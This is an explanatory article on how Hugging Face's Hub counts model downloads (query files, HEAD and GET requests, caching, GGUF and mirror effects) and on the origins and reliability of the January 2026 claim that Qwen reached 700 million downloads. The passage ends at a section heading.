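# What Hugging Face download counts measure for Qwen and other open models

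## Hugging Face, open-weight models and the Qwen family

Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, a website where developers publish AI models for others to download. The Hub shows a download count for each model. Qwen is a family of models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Alibaba, journalists and researchers cite Qwen's very large download counts as evidence that it is the most widely used family of open AI models in the world. The strength of this evidence depends on what the Hub counts as a download, which models the total includes and what period it covers.

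### Open weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run with suitable software. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that make up a stored model. Developers set them by training, in which a program processes a large amount of text, images or sound and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions.

A closed model stays on its maker's computers. Customers send it text through an API (a connection that lets one program make requests of another), and the maker bills them for what they use. Alibaba offers both closed and open-weight models. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, without releasing the weights. Developers pay $1.50 per million tokens (fragments of words) they send to the model and $4.50 per million it returns, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without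 open weights*. Less than three weeks later, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model that anyone may download, modify and use commercially (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*). People can download only the smaller model, so even a perfect download count would miss part of the use of Qwen.

Open models come with different licences. Alibaba's first open models were free for businesses only if they had fewer than 100 million monthly users, according to TechNode (2023). The December 2026 model has the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence with no such limit. Newspapers tend to call both "open source". The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists open weights and open source separately. The distinction is useful in practice because a company can publish a model's weights and still hold back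 the data and code that another developer would need to train it again. It hardly matters for counting downloads, because in both cases people can download the weights from the Hub.

### The Hub and what a repository holds

Hugging Face says its Hub holds more than three million models, along with a million datasets and two million small applications. Its *Hub documentation* calls the unit of storage a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. One model normally has one repository, and each repository has its own address and download count.

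The repository for Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest Qwen text models, holds ten files totalling 1.52 GB, of which a single weights file takes up 1.5 GB. It also contains a licence, a README that describes the model, and several files for the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Another file, config.json, is 726 bytes and lists the model's type and dimensions so that software can assemble it. The download count usually depends on config.json rather than the weights file.

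A person can download a repository's files by hand in a browser, but more often a program fetches them. In the Hub's instructions for one large Qwen model, a developer writes the model's name, "Qwen/Qwen3.5-397B-A17B", in one line of code, and the software finds the repository and loads the files. A similar one-line command starts a server that answers requests with the model. A script containing such a line can run again without anyone visiting the Hub.

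### Parameters, memory and quantization

The "0.6B" in a model's name means 0.6 billion parameters. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and it largely determines what hardware the model needs, because a computer has to hold the parameters in memory to run the model at a reasonable speed.

Developers commonly publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB, which is most of the memory of a laptop with 16 GB. Quantization shrinks the model by rounding each parameter to the nearest of a few permitted values. With 4-bit numbers, each parameter has 16 possible values instead of 65,536 and takes half a byte, so the same model needs 3.5 GB. Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, but often so little that people accept the loss to fit the model on their machine.

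The same arithmetic for four Qwen models gives these sizes for the weights alone:

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 794 GB | 199 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger. The software project behind RLX's *qwen3-0.6b* keeps the smallest of these models in two forms, the original weights at 1.4 GiB and a 4-bit version at 378 MiB. The 4-bit file is in GGUF, a single-file format for running models, usually quantized ones, on personal computers. Running a model also takes working memory, which grows with the length of the text.

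Either version of the 0.6B model fits easily on an ordinary laptop, but the largest model in the table does not, even at 4 bits. Dell lists Qwen's 397-billion-parameter model as compatible with its XE9680, a data-centre server with Nvidia H200 chips. The "A17B" in the model's name refers to its mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. That part is 17 billion of the 397 billion parameters, according to the page for NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-NVFP4* (2026), a quantized copy that Nvidia made and published. This design saves computation but much less memory, because the active part changes from token to token and the rest has to stay loaded.

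Far more machines can run a small model than a large one. In its spring review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face (2026) reported that small models are downloaded at far higher rates than very large ones, and attributed this to cost, speed and the hardware people have. Part of the gap also comes from automated systems that download small models repeatedly.

### Qwen since 2023

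Alibaba's cloud division introduced Qwen in April 2023 as a closed language model named Tongyi Qianwen. In August it published two smaller models, Qwen-7B and its conversational version, Qwen-7B-Chat, on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, Alibaba's own site for sharing models (Alibaba Cloud, 2023). Alibaba was the first large Chinese technology company to open a model of its own in this way. Later that month it released Qwen-VL and Qwen-VL-Chat, which take images as well as text and answer questions about the images. *China leaps forward in the A.I. arms race* (Confino, 2023) covers these two models.

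Alibaba has continued to release Qwen models several at a time, in several sizes, each in more than one version. A model family is all the models released under one name, and Qwen's now includes text models from 0.6 billion parameters to hundreds of billions, models that read images and video, and others such as Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, which turns speech into text. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this breadth as a deliberate strategy. By its account, Alibaba never relied on one flagship model, and developers came to reuse Qwen models as parts of many different systems.

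Alibaba had released nearly 400 open Qwen models by January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). By August it had released more than 460, according to a company statement quoted in Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Many of these models are closely related. For example, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-0.6B are the same size and generation, but the base model has had only the first stage of training, while Qwen3-0.6B has also been trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Each has its own repository and download count.

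People also make derivative models by changing existing ones, for example by training them further on medical records or on a language that the original handles badly. Alibaba reported more than 180,000 Qwen derivatives in January and more than 300,000 in August. Outsiders made most of these, in repositories that Alibaba does not control, so anyone calculating a total for Qwen has to decide whether to include them.

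### The two public counters

The Hub publishes two download counts for each repository. The 30-day count appears on the model's page as "Downloads last month". In May 2026, the page for Qwen3-0.6B-Base showed 521,724. According to Hugging Face's figures, about half of all models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads in total.

Programs can read the same number through the Hub's API, in a field named "downloads". The name misleads people because the field covers only the last 30 days. In *Model download statistics*, a 2025 thread on the company's forum, an academic who was recording the figures every night asked why the "total" for an OpenAI speech model had gone down. A reply quoted the 30-day definition. The count falls when the day that leaves the 30-day window had more downloads than the day that enters it.

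The all-time count runs from the creation of the repository, and a program has to request it explicitly. The count should only rise, but in June 2026 it fell for several popular models, as a developer who stored daily readings showed in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19,704,972 on 8 June to 18,001,904 on 13 June, a loss of 1.7 million. Over the same days, a second Qwen model lost 3.6 percent and a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lost 10.4 percent. Hugging Face's staff replied that this was a known issue they were working on, but gave no cause in the thread. A total may therefore differ by several percent from the total a week later, in either direction, which is a good reason to date every figure.

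Both public download counts are for single repositories, so a figure for the whole Qwen family is a sum over hundreds of repositories that someone chose to include. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* explains that organisations that pay for a business plan get a dashboard with the total for everything they have published, either for all time or for the last month. Outsiders have to add up the counts themselves.

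### Why people cite download counts

The maker of a closed model knows a lot about how it is used, because every request passes through the maker's own computers. Alibaba, for example, can count the customers of Qwen4-Max and bill them by the token. It mostly cannot do this with an open-weight model. A hospital or a software company can download the files from the Hub and run them on its own machines for years without opening an Alibaba account, so Alibaba has no count of such users to publish. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) makes the related point that one open model can be used in thousands of products that its developer does not operate.

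Downloading is the only step in this process that leaves a public trace, so people who want to measure adoption start there. Rai describes download and derivative figures as one measure of influence in the AI race between the United States and China. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues use weekly download histories for 851,000 models, from June 2020 to August 2025, to trace who holds power in the field. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models by country and company, combines downloads with derivatives, performance and the share of work that models do on commercial services. In *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, Bourdois explicitly states the usual assumption that models with massive download numbers are the ones people use in the real world.

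Download counts are a reasonable starting point and may be enough for a rough picture. In its advice to researchers, however, Hugging Face calls them "useful but imperfect" and warns that they are less reliable for fine rankings and absolute comparisons, the kind made in headlines about the most downloaded model. The limits come partly from how the Hub counts downloads. Its servers count requests for particular files as they receive them, and Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* specifies that the user's machine sends no extra information for this purpose, so the count cannot show whether anyone ran the model.

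In January 2026 the Qwen team put the family's downloads on Hugging Face at 700 million. The Hub had about 13 million registered users in 2025, so that is more than fifty Qwen downloads per registered user. People can download public models without registering, but it still seems unlikely that people decided to try Qwen 700 million times. The meaning of the figure depends on what Hugging Face counts as a download.

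## How a request for one Qwen file becomes a download

The Hub counts a download each time its servers receive a request for a repository's query file, which represents the whole repository. For an ordinary Qwen text model, the query file is config.json. Requests for other files, including the weights, don't add to the count.

Hugging Face designed the rule to avoid counting one download many times. A repository may hold its weights in several pieces and formats, so one person fetching one model can send dozens of requests. Most programs that load a model need config.json, so the number of requests for that file is closer to the number of times someone fetched the model.

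### From request to count

Programs fetch files from the Hub over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. A GET request fetches a file, while a HEAD request returns only information about it, such as its size.

Suppose a developer loads Qwen3-0.6B for the first time with transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models. Transformers uses another library, huggingface_hub, to fetch the files. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, that library deals with config.json in the first three steps below, and the Hub then does the counting:

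1. The library builds an address from the repository's name, the version and the file's name. If the developer has not chosen a version, it uses "main", the current one.
2. It sends a HEAD request to that address. The Hub returns the file's size, an identifier for the current commit (a saved state of the repository) and an ETag, a code that identifies the exact contents of the file.
3. It looks for a file with that ETag in the cache, a folder on the developer's computer. On a first load there is none, so it sends a GET request and saves the file.
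4. The Hub checks whether config.json is a query file for this kind of repository. It is, so the count goes up.

The library then fetches the tokenizer files and the weights in much the same way, but the Hub does not count those requests, even though they carry nearly all of the data. A developer who cancels halfway through downloading the weights has already added to the count. A program that reads config.json only to look up the model's dimensions also adds to it.

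A first load may add two downloads, though this is less clear. Hugging Face states that the Hub counts "every HTTP request to these files, including GET and HEAD". Read literally, the HEAD request in step 2 and the GET request in step 3 are two downloads. The documentation does not mention merging them. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, one user had the impression that models loaded with the standard transformers command "get counted at a high rate". That would fit the literal reading, but it is weak evidence.

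### Query files for different kinds of model

Software libraries store models in different ways, and some models have no config.json. The Hub therefore has a default list of query files and separate rules for particular libraries and formats.

| Kind of repository | Requests that count |
|---|---|
| Default | config.json, config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml or meta.yaml |
| NeMo, Nvidia's library for speech and language models | Any file ending in .nemo |
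| GGUF | Every file ending in .gguf |
| Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation | model_index.json, and any weights file in the top folder |

Other libraries may use adapter_config.json, which describes a small add-on to an existing model, or pytorch_model.bin, which contains the model's weights. Most of these rules are in public code, and anyone can propose a new one. VFIMamba, a system for generating extra video frames, has a rule that its developers registered this way.

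The Hub has a special rule for GGUF files because each one contains everything a program needs to run the model. A GGUF repository often holds the same model at several levels of precision, with one file for each. The Hub counts each GGUF file downloaded, so a person who copies the whole repository adds as many downloads as it has GGUF files. Hugging Face acknowledges this double counting but expects it to be uncommon, since most users and programs fetch a single file. Publishers often split the GGUF version of a very large model into parts, and under this rule each part would count separately.

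An image-generation model in the diffusers format consists of several smaller models, each in its own subfolder with its own weights. The diffusers library loads the model by first requesting model_index.json, which lists these smaller models. The Hub counts that request but ignores the weights in the subfolders. Some other image programs don't use model_index.json and require the user to download one large weights file from the top folder by hand, so the Hub counts those files too. Someone who downloads a whole repository with two such weights files would add at least three to its count. Hugging Face keeps this rule in its internal code, so outsiders cannot propose changes to it as they can to the rules for other libraries.

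The general rule seems to have stayed the same since at least October 2024, when it was in Hugging Face's documentation. Forum users described it in the same terms in late 2025, in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, and again in June 2026. The rules for individual libraries may have changed during that time, which could raise or lower a model's count even if people used the model the same way.

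### Requests that add nothing

Hugging Face counts only some file requests as downloads, though the count is often described more broadly. *The ATOM Report* defines a download as "any HTTP request to the model file hosting endpoint", the part of the Hub that serves files, and refers to Hugging Face's documentation for details. Downloading all ten files of Qwen3-0.6B would add at least ten to the model's count by that definition, but it adds one or two under Hugging Face's rule. The mistake does not affect the report's figures, which come from the Hub's own counters, but it misleads readers about what they include.

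Publishers have discovered the narrower rule when their models showed too few downloads. *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted* describes a publisher whose users fetched a model through huggingface_hub and Git LFS, an extension of the version-control program Git for large files. Neither route affected the count. The publisher then added a dummy config.yaml unrelated to the model, and the Hub counted requests for that file.

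A wrong tag can evidently hide all of a model's downloads. Another publisher had two models that showed zero downloads for months after their release in July 2025. Both repositories contained config.json, so the default rule should have worked. Hugging Face staff helped the publisher find the problem, and the counts appeared once the publisher removed the tag "colpali" from the models. ColPali is the name of a library, so the tag had presumably made the Hub look for a different query file.

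### Loading a saved model again

Once a model is on a computer, the library does not transfer it again unless a file has changed. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the library names each saved file after a code calculated from its contents, so it can recognise a file it already has, even in a newer version of the repository. Several programs can share the same cache, and Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* lists oMLX, which runs models on Apple computers, as one of them.

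Loading a saved Qwen model again should add to its download count, even though no file is downloaded again. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* says that the library's download function sends a request to check for a newer version of a file even when the latest version is in the cache. In the source code, this check is the HEAD request from step 2, and the Hub counts HEAD requests for query files. This contradicts a reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, which says that later runs use the cache and create no new counted requests.

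That conclusion combines statements from separate Hugging Face documents, and the company does not state it in any of them. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite, a member of Hugging Face's Data for Research group, mentions the treatment of local cache hits as one of the choices that affect the count, but does not say which choice the Hub has made. The literal reading is still the most likely, because the documentation names HEAD requests and gives no exception for files already in a cache.

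Transformers may send very few requests when it loads a saved model. A developer who had read its code explained in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* that the library takes the commit identifier from the configuration and uses it to look for the remaining files in the cache. If it finds them all, the only request may be for config.json, which counts as a download. Someone who restarts a program twenty times in an afternoon could therefore add twenty downloads while transferring almost no data.

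There are several ways to load a saved model without contacting the Hub:

- The developer can set HF_HUB_OFFLINE to 1, which stops all requests to the Hub. Hugging Face suggests this for slow connections, since it also makes loading faster.
- An option named local_files_only does the same for a single file.
- If the developer asks for an exact commit by its 40-character identifier and the file is already saved, the library opens it straight away. The contents of a commit never change, so there is nothing to check.

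Companies that run models for customers have good reasons to do one of these things, because they want the same version on every machine and don't want their service to depend on another company's website. So their restarts are probably less likely to appear in the count than those of someone experimenting at home with the default settings.

Updates to the library may also change the counts. In July 2026 Hugging Face's *[v1.22.0] Sandboxes, faster downloads, and a rebuilt CLI* introduced a faster way to check a whole repository that is already in the cache. The library used to send one request per file, including one for config.json. It now sends a single request to find out which commit is current and reads the list of files from disk. That request is not for a query file, so it should not count as a download. As developers install the new version, some models may show fewer downloads even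 if people use them as before. The size of the effect depends on how many programs fetch whole repositories this way, and Hugging Face has given no estimate.

### Repeated requests from one user

The Hub counts datasets differently. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, it counts everything a user fetches from a dataset within five minutes as one download, to avoid counting one person several times. It tells users apart by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If a faulty script requested the same file every minute for an hour, a dataset would gain about 12 downloads and a model at least 60.

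Before September 2024, the Hub counted dataset downloads by how many times programs called a particular loading command, excluding Hugging Face's own automated tests on GitHub. The documentation for models mentions no such exclusion.

Hugging Face says in its guide for publishers that download figures "are not deduplicated by user". Organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans can export daily downloads for each of their repositories, which gives them more history than the public counters, but these figures also include repeated requests from the same user.

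To estimate the number of separate users, a publisher needs the request logs, which Hugging Face sells as an addition to its Enterprise Plus plan. Each line records the time of one request, whether it was GET or HEAD, the repository, the country, the software that sent it, and a scrambled code for the user's account or, if the user was not logged in, the IP address. Hugging Face does not calculate the estimate, but the publisher can do so by removing the HEAD requests and counting the different codes that remain.

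If Alibaba bought these logs, it could estimate how many separate users had fetched Qwen from its own repositories. The logs cover only an organisation's own models and datasets, so Alibaba could not make the same estimate for copies and derivatives that other people publish. The estimate would be approximate because everyone at a university may share one IP address, and a rented cloud machine may have a new one each time it starts. Yjernite lists changing addresses and VPNs (services that replace a user's address with another) among the reasons the counts are hard to interpret.

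### An illustrative day

Suppose a small Qwen model has two repositories, one with the original weights and one with ten GGUF files. Four things happen in one day:

- A student loads the original model for the first time.
- A software company's test system starts 200 fresh machines, each with an empty cache, and each loads the original model once.
- A hobbyist copies the entire GGUF repository.
- A bank downloads the original model once, saves it on its own servers and uses it to answer questions from a million customers.

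The numbers below are invented, but they follow from the counting rule. The table shows both possibilities because it is uncertain whether a HEAD request and the GET request after it count as one download or two.

| Event | If the pair counts once | If both requests count |
|---|---|---|
| Student's first load | 1 | 2 |
| 200 test machines | 200 | 400 |
| Copy of ten GGUF files | 10 | 10 or more |
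| Bank with a million customers | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **212** | **414 or more** |

If each pair counts once, the test system produces at least 94 percent of the total downloads, although nobody at the company chose the model that day. It pulled the model automatically 200 times, and this kind of traffic mostly affects small models. Nearly all the people who benefit from the model do so through the bank, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the downloads.

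A model's download count can rise because a company changes how it runs the model. If the bank ran the model on 500 temporary servers that each fetched it from the Hub, it would add at least 500 downloads while serving the same million customers.

The five-minute rule for datasets would remove some of this repetition. If the test machines shared one IP address and started together, and the hobbyist's requests all fell within one five-minute period, the four events would count as four downloads. If each test machine had its own address, the total would be 203. The rule works well for one person fetching many files, but it does little to reduce the count from a large test system in the cloud.

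### Use that the Hub does not record

Many companies keep their own copies of software and models to control which versions their staff use. JFrog sells a system for this called Artifactory. When a developer sets HF_ENDPOINT to their employer's Artifactory server, huggingface_hub requests models from that server, under the same names, instead of from the public Hub. If Artifactory has to fetch a model from the Hub first, the Hub may count the whole company's downloads as one.

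The public count omits requests served from a private copy, whether they come from people or automated systems. JFrog recommends applying the setting to automated build and test systems so that every step uses it. A company that does this could start thousands of test machines without affecting Qwen's public count, while a similar company without Artifactory might add thousands of downloads a day.

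*The ATOM Report* notes that cloud providers and software companies may also keep copies of popular models for their customers, and that some people download models from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. ModelScope serves mainly Chinese developers, so Hugging Face's counts probably miss a larger share of downloads for Qwen than for American models such as Meta's Llama.

According to the report, the broad trends and the relations between models should hold outside the Hub too. This is plausible for large differences, but nobody outside these companies has the figures to check it. We also have no reason to think that missed downloads balance out repeated ones, because repeated requests mostly raise the counts of small models that are convenient for testing, while the models undercounted because of private copies are mostly those in regular commercial use.

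### Corrections and unexplained changes

Hugging Face sometimes removes downloads it has identified as spam. According to yjernite, the figures depend partly on whether it removes them before or after counting them. If it removes them afterwards, a total that a journalist copied correctly may no longer match the one on the Hub.

Some download counts are high enough to raise doubts. In *Report*, llama-anon pointed to an audio model with 758 million downloads in one month and asked whether the counter was faulty. That monthly count is higher than the Qwen team's January 2026 figure for its entire model family.

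The all-time counts fell over several days in June 2026. The readings in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* show that Qwen3.5-4B lost 1.7 million downloads, 375,759 of them on the first day and the rest over the next four. People were presumably still downloading the model during those days, and the new downloads would have offset part of the reduction, so the Hub probably removed more than 1.7 million.

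A forum member who looked into the problem suggested several possible causes, including the removal of automated traffic, a change in query files and a fault in the counting system, but could not tell which was right. They also found no promise from Hugging Face that the all-time count would never fall. Earlier, in June 2025, Hugging Face staff had reported a bug that affected updates to both the 30-day and all-time counts.

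*The ATOM Report* has calculated monthly downloads since August 2025 by subtracting one all-time total from the next. With this method, a correction to old downloads looks like a weak or even negative month. The forum member advised recording any fall in the total as a revision and leaving that day's downloads blank.

For the period before July 2025, the ATOM researchers obtained monthly figures directly from Hugging Face for several large developers. They found large swings and "unexplainable features" in the data, so they treated days with counts too far outside the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the daily values, as errors and removed them. They report that this greatly improved the data. This kind of filter can also remove genuine peaks, such as the days after a popular model comes out, so its results are estimates too.

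### Counts as a noisy variable

Yjernite advises researchers to treat download counts as a "noisy variable", meaning one with a lot of variation unrelated to what they want to study, and to account for this when they present their results. Some of the noise arises because the query files differ between types of model. Downloads from a repository that combines a model with an add-on, or holds several quantized versions, may be counted under a different rule from those for a single ordinary model.

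A total for the Qwen family adds requests for config.json in the text models to requests for individual files in the GGUF repositories, as if both were the same unit. The total is still useful for tracking large changes. If Qwen's downloads grow several times over in a year, across many models of different sizes, a change in one counting rule is unlikely to explain the growth. A lead of a few percent over another family is much weaker evidence, because a spam correction or one busy test system could reverse it.

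Such cases support Hugging Face's warning about fine rankings. Trends over many months are safer if the counting method and the software people use stay much the same. The software probably did not stay the same over any series that runs through July 2026, when the new version of huggingface_hub began sending fewer requests for models already on a computer.

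## The January 2026 claim of 700 million downloads

In January 2026, news outlets reported that Qwen had reached 700 million downloads on Hugging Face. Many added that Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama in total downloads by October 2025, and that in December it had more downloads than the next eight most popular models combined. Different articles credited the numbers to the Qwen team, Hugging Face or a firm named AIBase. The numbers probably all come from one dataset that the researchers Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand collect for Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter on AI models. Lambert and Brand later used the same dataset in *The ATOM Report*.

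### How the figures reached the news

The earliest known version of the December comparison is in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published on 7 January 2026. Interconnects, which was tracking 1,152 language models at the time, found that Qwen had more downloads in December than the eight other organisations in its comparison combined. Those eight were Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). The post's text gives no overall total for Qwen.

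On 9 January, AIBase published a report with a very similar comparison. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba owns, covered the report on 12 January. *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm* (Lahiri, 2026) summarised the story for investors the same day. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published its own article on 13 January and did not mention AIBase.

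| Date | Publisher | Source given for the 700 million | Source given for the December comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Interconnects | No total in the text | Its own count |
| 12 January | Lahiri | None | AIBase, using Hugging Face data |
| 13 January | Xinhua | The Qwen team | Hugging Face data |

Interconnects had warned that downloads are "a very noisy metric", but neither Lahiri nor Xinhua repeated the warning. Xinhua also left out the word "estimated", which Lahiri had used to describe Qwen's December downloads. "Estimated" was accurate because neither of the Hub's public counters gives a figure for a calendar month.

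Some coverage also misstated what the number measured. *Qwen tops global AI rankings with 700 million users* (2026), which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted on its website, correctly refers to downloads in the text but to users in the headline. Another repost, *Qwen becomes world’s most downloaded AI system with 700 million users*, has the same error. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Overtakes Western Rivals In Global AI Adoption* refers to downloads in the article but to 700 million "installs" in the image caption.

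Alibaba's user count at the time was for a different product, its Qwen chat app, which had 30 million monthly active users by early December, according to TechBriefly (2025). The app's users send their questions to Alibaba's servers, so they don't need to download anything from Hugging Face.

### AIBase

AIBase seems to be mainly a news site, though Lahiri and MEXC both call it a consultancy. Its entry on Peerlist, a site where people present their products, advertises AI news, tutorials and a guide to AI products. Firsto, another product directory, lists it as an AI news and development platform. The Chinese site AI在线 reposts AIBase's daily column, which is billed as a three-minute summary of the day's main AI events.

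Searches in English and Chinese found neither AIBase's January report nor the South China Morning Post's article about it. The other articles say AIBase used Hugging Face data but do not explain how, so its method is unknown.

AIBase could have done the calculation itself by adding up the 30-day counts of all the relevant repositories at the end of December, which would have given a good estimate for the month. It seems more likely that AIBase took the comparison from Interconnects, since it mostly summarises other people's news and the post had come out two days before. It must also have had other material, because Lahiri quotes its statement that developers had built "tens of thousands of real-world applications" on Qwen, and the Interconnects post contains nothing like that.

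### Comparing the claim with the Interconnects data

The best evidence that the figures came from Interconnects is that Xinhua names the same eight rival organisations as the Interconnects post. Someone ranking developers independently would probably have listed a different eight, because this list omits Google and Microsoft.

The December comparison also holds in the numbers that Lambert and Brand published later. *The ATOM Report* lists 87.5 million downloads for Qwen in December 2025 and 61.3 million for the eight others combined.

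The report does not give Qwen's total for January, but it gives enough other figures to estimate it. Qwen had 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, and the report's monthly labels refer to the first day of the month. It had 153.6 million downloads in February. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Subtracting February's downloads from the March total leaves 788.5 million on 1 February.
2. January's downloads are unknown. If they were somewhere between the December and February levels, they were between 87.5 million and 153.6 million.
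3. Subtracting these from 788.5 million gives a total on 1 January of between 635 million and 701 million.

AIBase published its report on 9 January, after Qwen had gained another eight days of downloads. If January's downloads were spread evenly over the month, the total had reached between 675 million and 724 million by then. The claimed 700 million is near the middle of that range.

In mid-December 2025, TechBriefly and Çelebi (2025), in *Alibaba’s Qwen3 surpasses Llama as top open-source model*, reported more than 600 million downloads for Qwen3, the generation that Alibaba introduced in April 2025. Both credited the figure to a year-end review published on 14 December, *2025 Open Models Year in Review* (Brand and Lambert, 2025). Working back from 1 January at December's average rate gives between 584 million and 650 million downloads for 14 December, so this earlier figure is also consistent.

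That range covers all generations of Qwen, so the articles were probably wrong to attribute the 600 million to Qwen3 alone. If Qwen3 had that many, the older models would have had almost no downloads, but one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had 175 million by May 2026.

The estimate for January depends on the date of Qwen's total of 942.1 million. One caption in *The ATOM Report* compares it with other developers' totals on 27 March 2026. If the Qwen total were also from 27 March, and downloads had continued at February's rate, the total on 1 January would have been about 490 million to 560 million, and the claim of 700 million would be much too high for this series. But 1 March is the more likely date, because it fits the report's stated rule for dates and because the December figure of 600 million would be impossible if the total were from 27 March.

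Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the dataset behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* and reported more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. This is more than the January claim for every Qwen model since 2023, even though they counted only downloads within a year of each model's release, which should have lowered their figure. The two datasets may differ in which models they include and how they treat unusual days, but the published descriptions aren't enough to confirm this.

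This disagreement makes Interconnects a more likely source for the claim, because not every reasonable method would produce 700 million. The Qwen team could have used the total on Hugging Face's dashboard for publishers. That total would have included Qwen models that Interconnects leaves out, so it would probably have been higher.

The link is an inference, because none of the January articles credits Interconnects and the estimate for 9 January covers a range of about 50 million. If the inference is right, AIBase, the South China Morning Post and Xinhua all reported the same count by two researchers. It would be a mistake to treat the Qwen team's statement and AIBase's report as independent confirmation of each other.

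### The "next eight most popular" models

Interconnects described its eight organisations as every other organisation it was tracking, not as the next most popular. That description was not quite right, since the same post includes Google among the five organisations whose models people most often train further. The post also says that adoption of models from Z.ai, Nvidia, Moonshot and MiniMax tends to look like "a rounding error". These four are half of the list that Xinhua presented as Qwen's most popular rivals.

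Google almost certainly belongs in the top nine. *The ATOM Report* lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size categories, with all-time counts as of 23 May 2026. Google's gemma-3-1b-it had 36.5 million downloads, t5gemma-b-b-prefixlm had 17.5 million, and gemma-3-12b-it had 17.2 million. Microsoft's image-captioning models Florence-2-large and Florence-2-base had 32.6 million combined.

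MiniMax makes large models, and none of them appear in any of the seven lists. The tenth-place model in the category for the largest models had only 3.8 million downloads, so one small Google model probably had more downloads than all of MiniMax's models combined. Moonshot's most downloaded model had 11.7 million, and Z.ai's had 7.9 million.

Hugging Face's own figures for 2026 also put Google ahead of Meta, with 418 million downloads to Meta's 227 million in the first seven months of the year, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Interconnects had ranked DeepSeek and Meta directly behind Qwen. The Hugging Face figures cover a later period and may include kinds of model that Interconnects does not track, but the gap between Google and Meta is large.

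Qwen would probably still have led in December if Google and Microsoft had been included. It was 26.2 million downloads ahead of the eight combined, so Google and Microsoft would have needed more than 26.2 million between them that month to overtake it. The two Gemma 3 models in the lists together averaged just under 4 million downloads a month from their release in March 2025 until May 2026. Google has many other models, and *The ATOM Report* gives no monthly total for the company, so it isn't certain that Qwen would have stayed ahead.

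By February the lead was much larger, with 153.6 million downloads for Qwen and 71.2 million for the eight organisations. Between December and February, Qwen's average daily downloads rose 94 percent, from 2.8 million to 5.5 million, while those of the eight organisations rose 29 percent. Lambert and Brand point out that Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February, which may exaggerate the difference.

Xinhua also reported the Qwen team's statement that Qwen's downloads had grown the fastest among the "five major open-source model vendors" since the second half of 2025. Xinhua did not name the five vendors or say how growth was measured. The five families on the main chart in *The ATOM Report* are Qwen, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Qwen added the most downloads of the five, but OpenAI grew faster in percentage terms because its new open models started from zero in summer 2025 and had 79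 million downloads by March 2026.

### How Lambert and Brand count

*The ATOM Report* covers about 1,500 models that Lambert and Brand chose by hand, up from 1,152 in January. To qualify, a model must have come out after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and it must accept and produce text. It may also accept images or other input.

The tracked list leaves out image generators, as well as embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare passages. Lambert and Brand want to measure the models that shape the field's development. They argue that small specialised models, such as those that sort text into categories, can dominate download figures while having little effect on technical progress.

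This choice is reasonable for their purpose, but the news articles applied the 700 million figure to the whole Qwen family, which then had nearly 400 models. If the figure came from the tracked list, it left out some of those models, and the family's true total was higher.

The download figures for these models come from two sources. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand historical data from November 2023 to 10 July 2025 for six large developers: Meta, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. Since early July 2025, they have run their own program, which records every public model's all-time download count once a day, and they calculate monthly downloads from the differences between those counts.

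Lambert and Brand join the two parts by adding the monthly differences to the older total. Suppose they had counted 200 million downloads for a model in the older data after removing some suspicious days, while the Hub's counter showed 230 million. If the counter rose to 260 million over the next month, they would add 30 million to their own total and get 230 million. The 30 million downloads they had removed earlier would stay out of the series permanently. A total from *The ATOM Report* can therefore be lower than the sum of the Hub's counters for the same models on the same day.

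### The outlier filter

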